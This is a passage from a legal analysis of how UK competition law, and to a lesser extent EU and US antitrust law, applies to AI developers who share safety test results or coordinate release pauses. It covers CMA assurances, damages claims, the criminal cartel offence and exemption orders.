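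Without that promise, the companies could argue that they were not negligent, because they told the CMA what they planned and followed its answer. This argument might fail, since a company is negligent if it ought to have known that its agreement would restrict competition. However, under the CMA's guidance on penalties, genuine uncertainty about the law is a reason to reduce a fine, and the correspondence would be good evidence of that uncertainty.

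Separately, a court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years over a breach of competition law under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986. The CMA can promise not to apply for disqualification, but some sector regulators can also apply.

### Holding the CMA to its word

If the CMA broke a promise, the developers could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully and fairly. They would argue that the promise gave them a "legitimate expectation" that the CMA would keep it.

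The main test for relying on a public body's assurance comes from a 1989 tax case, *ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents*. The applicants had asked the Inland Revenue how it would tax certain bonds, and complained when it later taxed the bonds less favourably than they expected. The court ruled against them. It said an assurance must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and anyone relying on one must have disclosed everything relevant when asking for it.

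By this standard, "we will not fine you" is a much stronger assurance than "we do not expect to take enforcement action", which is closer to a forecast. A statement that the agreement "could be capable" of meeting the conditions for exemption is not a promise about what the CMA will do.

The CMA might be able to depart even from a clear promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it would have been so unfair as to be an abuse of power. But the court also said judges must weigh that unfairness against any overriding public interest.

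A promise not to fine four named companies resembles the one in *Coughlan*, because it concerns few people and costs the public little. A promise to leave a harmful agreement in place would be much harder to enforce, because the agreement would continue to harm customers. The CMA could therefore probably make the developers end their exchange, but would find it hard to fine them for having run it. A legitimate expectation also cannot override an Act of Parliament, so no assurance could make the CMA's view of the Chapter I prohibition binding on anyone else.

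The OFT assured TM Retail, a newsagent chain that was settling a case about tobacco prices, that it would benefit if others appealed successfully. Others did, and the OFT honoured the assurance by paying TM Retail the amount of its fine, about £2.7 million. Gallaher and Somerfield had settled without that assurance and demanded the same treatment, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2018. Similarly, a fifth developer could not safely rely on a private letter to A, B, C and D, because the CMA would have given it no assurance. It would have a better case if the CMA had published a prioritisation statement addressed to any developer that met the conditions.

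The developers' position would be weaker if they had left something out. Suppose they told the CMA that the charity would circulate scores in low, medium and high bands, but its staff routinely sent exact figures. The CMA would have given its view on a different arrangement, so the developers could not hold the CMA to it. An innocent mistake could have the same effect if it was important enough.

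A later change in the facts, such as A buying C, could have the same effect. The developers should keep a copy of everything they told the CMA, check it against what the charity actually does, and go back to the CMA before making a significant change.

A company would usually challenge a fine by appealing to the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), which can cancel or reduce it. Judges generally expect a company to use this right of appeal before seeking judicial review. The developers could raise the broken promise in that appeal. Judicial review would be more useful if the CMA withdrew its assurance without first listening to them. They would have to apply promptly, and no later than three months after the withdrawal.

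### Sector regulators

Several regulators besides Ofcom can enforce the Chapter I prohibition in their own industries under section 54 of the Act and related laws, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in financial services. If the charity also collected reports about AI systems that approve loans, the exchange could interest the FCA.

The CMA's advice does not bind these regulators, but they are unlikely to ignore it. Cardell notes that the law requires the CMA and the regulators to share information and consult each other about using these powers. The simplest precaution is to ask the CMA to consult the relevant regulator before replying, and to ask the regulator for its own written view.

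Competition advice also has no effect on other kinds of law. If an incident report included a customer's conversations with a chatbot, for example, the developers would still have to comply with data protection law.

### Damages claims and unenforceable terms

Anyone who suffers loss from a prohibited agreement can claim damages in the High Court or, under section 47A of the Act, in the CAT. Both can also grant injunctions, so a start-up that the charity had refused to admit could try to stop the exchange as well as claim compensation.

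Under section 58A, a final CMA decision that companies have broken the law binds the court in a later claim. Favourable informal advice does not bind the court to find that they complied. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 1980 case about the cosmetics company Lancôme. The European Commission had written to Lancôme that it saw no need to act against the company's distribution agreements. The court held that national judges could take the letter into account but were free to disagree with it.

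The CMA's advice would still help the developers indirectly. Without a CMA decision against the developers, claimants have to prove for themselves that the agreement restricts competition. A judge might also find the CMA's reasoning persuasive, but would give it less weight if the CMA had not checked the facts. If the claimants did prove a restriction, a letter from the CMA would not be enough to show that the agreement met the conditions for exemption.

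Consumers with small losses can claim together. With permission from the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), one person can represent everyone in a defined group in the UK, except those who opt out. In 2020 the Supreme Court cleared the way for such a claim against Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people.

Informal advice also cannot make a prohibited agreement enforceable. If C refused to pay its share of the charity's costs, it could argue that the agreement was void under section 2(4), and a judge would have to decide. In *Passmore v Morland*, a 1999 case about a pub's beer contract, the Court of Appeal held that an agreement can become void, or stop being void, as market conditions change. The developers should put duties such as confidentiality and payment in separate clauses, which might survive even if a judge struck out the rest.

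### The American subscribers' suit

Private claims can follow quickly, as *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* shows. Four consumers filed the case in California on 18 September 2026. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that an alleged agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to slow AI makes the subscriptions less valuable.

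The complaint relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times their loss). According to Stan, they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

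Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the proposal and the public replies of Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as agreement. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

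This argument has weaknesses. Executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and Lehane's statement shows cooperation but not necessarily an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

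The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. A future claimant could use a letter to the CMA in the same way. A, B, C and D should therefore write their request assuming that an opposing lawyer will eventually read it.

The status of the case is unclear. The available coverage dates from September, when the companies had not commented. No ruling, settlement or withdrawal was known as of early December 2026.

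Nothing the CMA says could end this suit, because the plaintiffs are suing in an American court under American law. British subscribers are not part of the proposed class, but could bring a similar claim in the CAT. If five million of them each lost £1 a month in value during a six-month pause, their total loss would be £30 million. They could recover that amount with interest, whereas American treble damages on the same loss would be £90 million. In either country, subscribers would have to show how much better the models would have been without the pause, which would be difficult.

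### Authorities in the EU and the United States

The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for agreements that restrict competition within the EU, and national authorities there can also act. Relying on another authority's opinion is a weak defence. In *Schenker* (2013), a group of Austrian freight companies had agreed prices after a law firm and an Austrian court both took a favourable view of their arrangement. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither view protected them from a fine under EU law. An informal view from the CMA, which is outside the EU, would be an even weaker defence.

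The developers could also ask the Commission for a guidance letter, since it issued its first two on novel questions in July 2025. Such letters do not bind courts either.

The US Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can all take action, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American AI industry but warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, and suggests that fear of scrutiny may have kept them from including unreleased ones. The charity's exchange covers unreleased models, so A, B, C and D would need American advice even if the CMA's answer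 was favourable.

A favourable business review letter from the US Justice Department would not stop private claims. For joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit private claimants to their actual loss if the companies notify the authorities of the project, but the Act does not make an unlawful project lawful.

### The criminal cartel offence

The cartel offence, in section 188 of the Enterprise Act 2002, applies to individuals rather than companies. A person commits it by agreeing with others that at least two competing businesses will do certain things, such as fix prices, share out customers, rig bids, or limit supply or production in the UK. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove dishonesty for agreements made since April 2014.

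An agreed limit on supply could fall within this offence even if its purpose was safety. If managers at A and B agreed that neither company would release in the UK a model scoring above 60, they would be agreeing to limit both companies' supply. A joint delay to a release could also limit supply. The charity's exchange should not, because each developer remains free to release any model at any time.

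It is less clear whether the offence covers an agreement to pause training. Training a model is not the same as supplying it, and the wording on production covers only products made in the UK, whereas many leading models are trained abroad. But a prosecutor could argue that the managers intended the pause to keep new models from British customers. Prosecutors could bring a case over an agreement made abroad only if someone had carried it out at least partly in the UK.

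Section 188A contains an exclusion for open arrangements. It applies if the plan itself provides for either of these steps:

- Customers receive the relevant information before they agree to buy the affected product.
- The parties publish the relevant information before carrying out the arrangement, by advertising it in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette, the official journals for public notices.

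The information must include the names of the businesses, the products affected and enough detail to show why the arrangement might otherwise be an offence. An announcement that "leading developers will work together on safety" would be too vague. A sufficient notice might state that businesses A and B will not supply UK customers with models that score above 60 on a named test until they have added certain safeguards.

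The Gazette is the safer choice for AI developers because it is difficult to inform every customer before a sale when millions of people subscribe through different websites and apps, and some already have a contract. Amodei's essay and the replies on social media would not meet the Gazette requirement, however many people read them.

Section 188B also provides three defences. Defendants can show that they did not intend to hide the nature of the arrangement from customers, that they did not intend to hide it from the CMA, or that they took reasonable steps beforehand to disclose it to lawyers for advice. An honest request to the CMA would be strong evidence for the second defence, but it would not guarantee immunity, because in England the Serious Fraud Office can also prosecute. Section 190 lets the CMA give an individual a written notice that prevents prosecution, except in Scotland, but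 an ordinary advice letter is not such a notice.

Prosecutions are rare, and one seems very unlikely over a safety measure that the developers had explained to the CMA. Publication is still worthwhile for any agreement that limits supply, because it is a small burden compared with the risk of prison. But it removes only the criminal offence, so the agreement could still break the Chapter I prohibition, and claimants would have a convenient description of it in the published notice.

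### Orders that change the law

Two kinds of order offer stronger protection because they change how the law applies, so the CMA, British courts and sector regulators must all follow them.

The first is a block exemption order under section 6 of the Competition Act. Before recommending one, the CMA must consult the public and conclude that the category of agreements is likely to meet the conditions for exemption. The Secretary of State can change the CMA's recommendation but cannot act without one.

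A block exemption could suit routine safety work. For example, it could cover exchanges of information about flaws in AI models, provided that an independent body removed launch dates and any developer could join. An agreement that met these terms would be valid and lawful under the Chapter I prohibition, so a claim for damages under that prohibition would fail. But the CMA could not properly recommend a block exemption for general pauses unless it thought they were likely to benefit consumers enough to meet the conditions for exemption.

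The second is a public policy exclusion order under Schedule 3 to the Act. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade can make one without a recommendation from the CMA, but only for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. It can cover one agreement or a whole category of agreements, and it can apply retrospectively. The agreement does not have to meet the conditions for exemption, so this is the more realistic order for a joint pause.

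In March 2020, for instance, ministers used an order to let supermarkets share staff, delivery vehicles and stock information during the pandemic. The order did not let them share cost or price information, and it required them to notify the government of their agreements. Ministers have also used these orders outside emergencies, such as for warship maintenance in 2006, so national security could be a basis for an order on AI.

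An order for AI safety could allow developers to hold back models for 30 days after the AI Security Institute identifies a serious common danger. Like the supermarket order, it could forbid them to discuss prices and require them to report each delay. An order would be harder to justify for an exchange of test results if the developers could make the exchange lawful by changing its safeguards.

Both orders concern the Chapter I prohibition, so they would not by themselves protect a company that abused a dominant position. They would not remove the cartel offence, so developers limiting supply should still publish a notice in the Gazette. A competitor could ask a court to cancel an order if the minister had exceeded the powers in the Act. Foreign authorities and courts would continue to apply their own law.

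| Risk | Effect of favourable informal advice | What would do more |
|---|---|---|
| CMA investigation | Makes one unlikely if the facts are complete and unchanged | Block exemption or exclusion order |
| CMA fine | Strong protection if the CMA expressly promises not to fine | Block exemption or exclusion order |
| Sector regulator | May influence the regulator but does not bind it | The regulator's own written view, or either order |
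| Damages claim in the UK | May persuade a judge but does not stop the claim | Block exemption or exclusion order |
| Unenforceable agreement | None | Block exemption or exclusion order |
| Cartel offence | Helps to show that nobody meant to hide the plan from the CMA | Gazette notice, or a written notice from the CMA under section 190 |
| EU action | None | European Commission guidance letter |
| US government action | None | Business review letter |
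| US private claim | None | An exemption passed by Congress |
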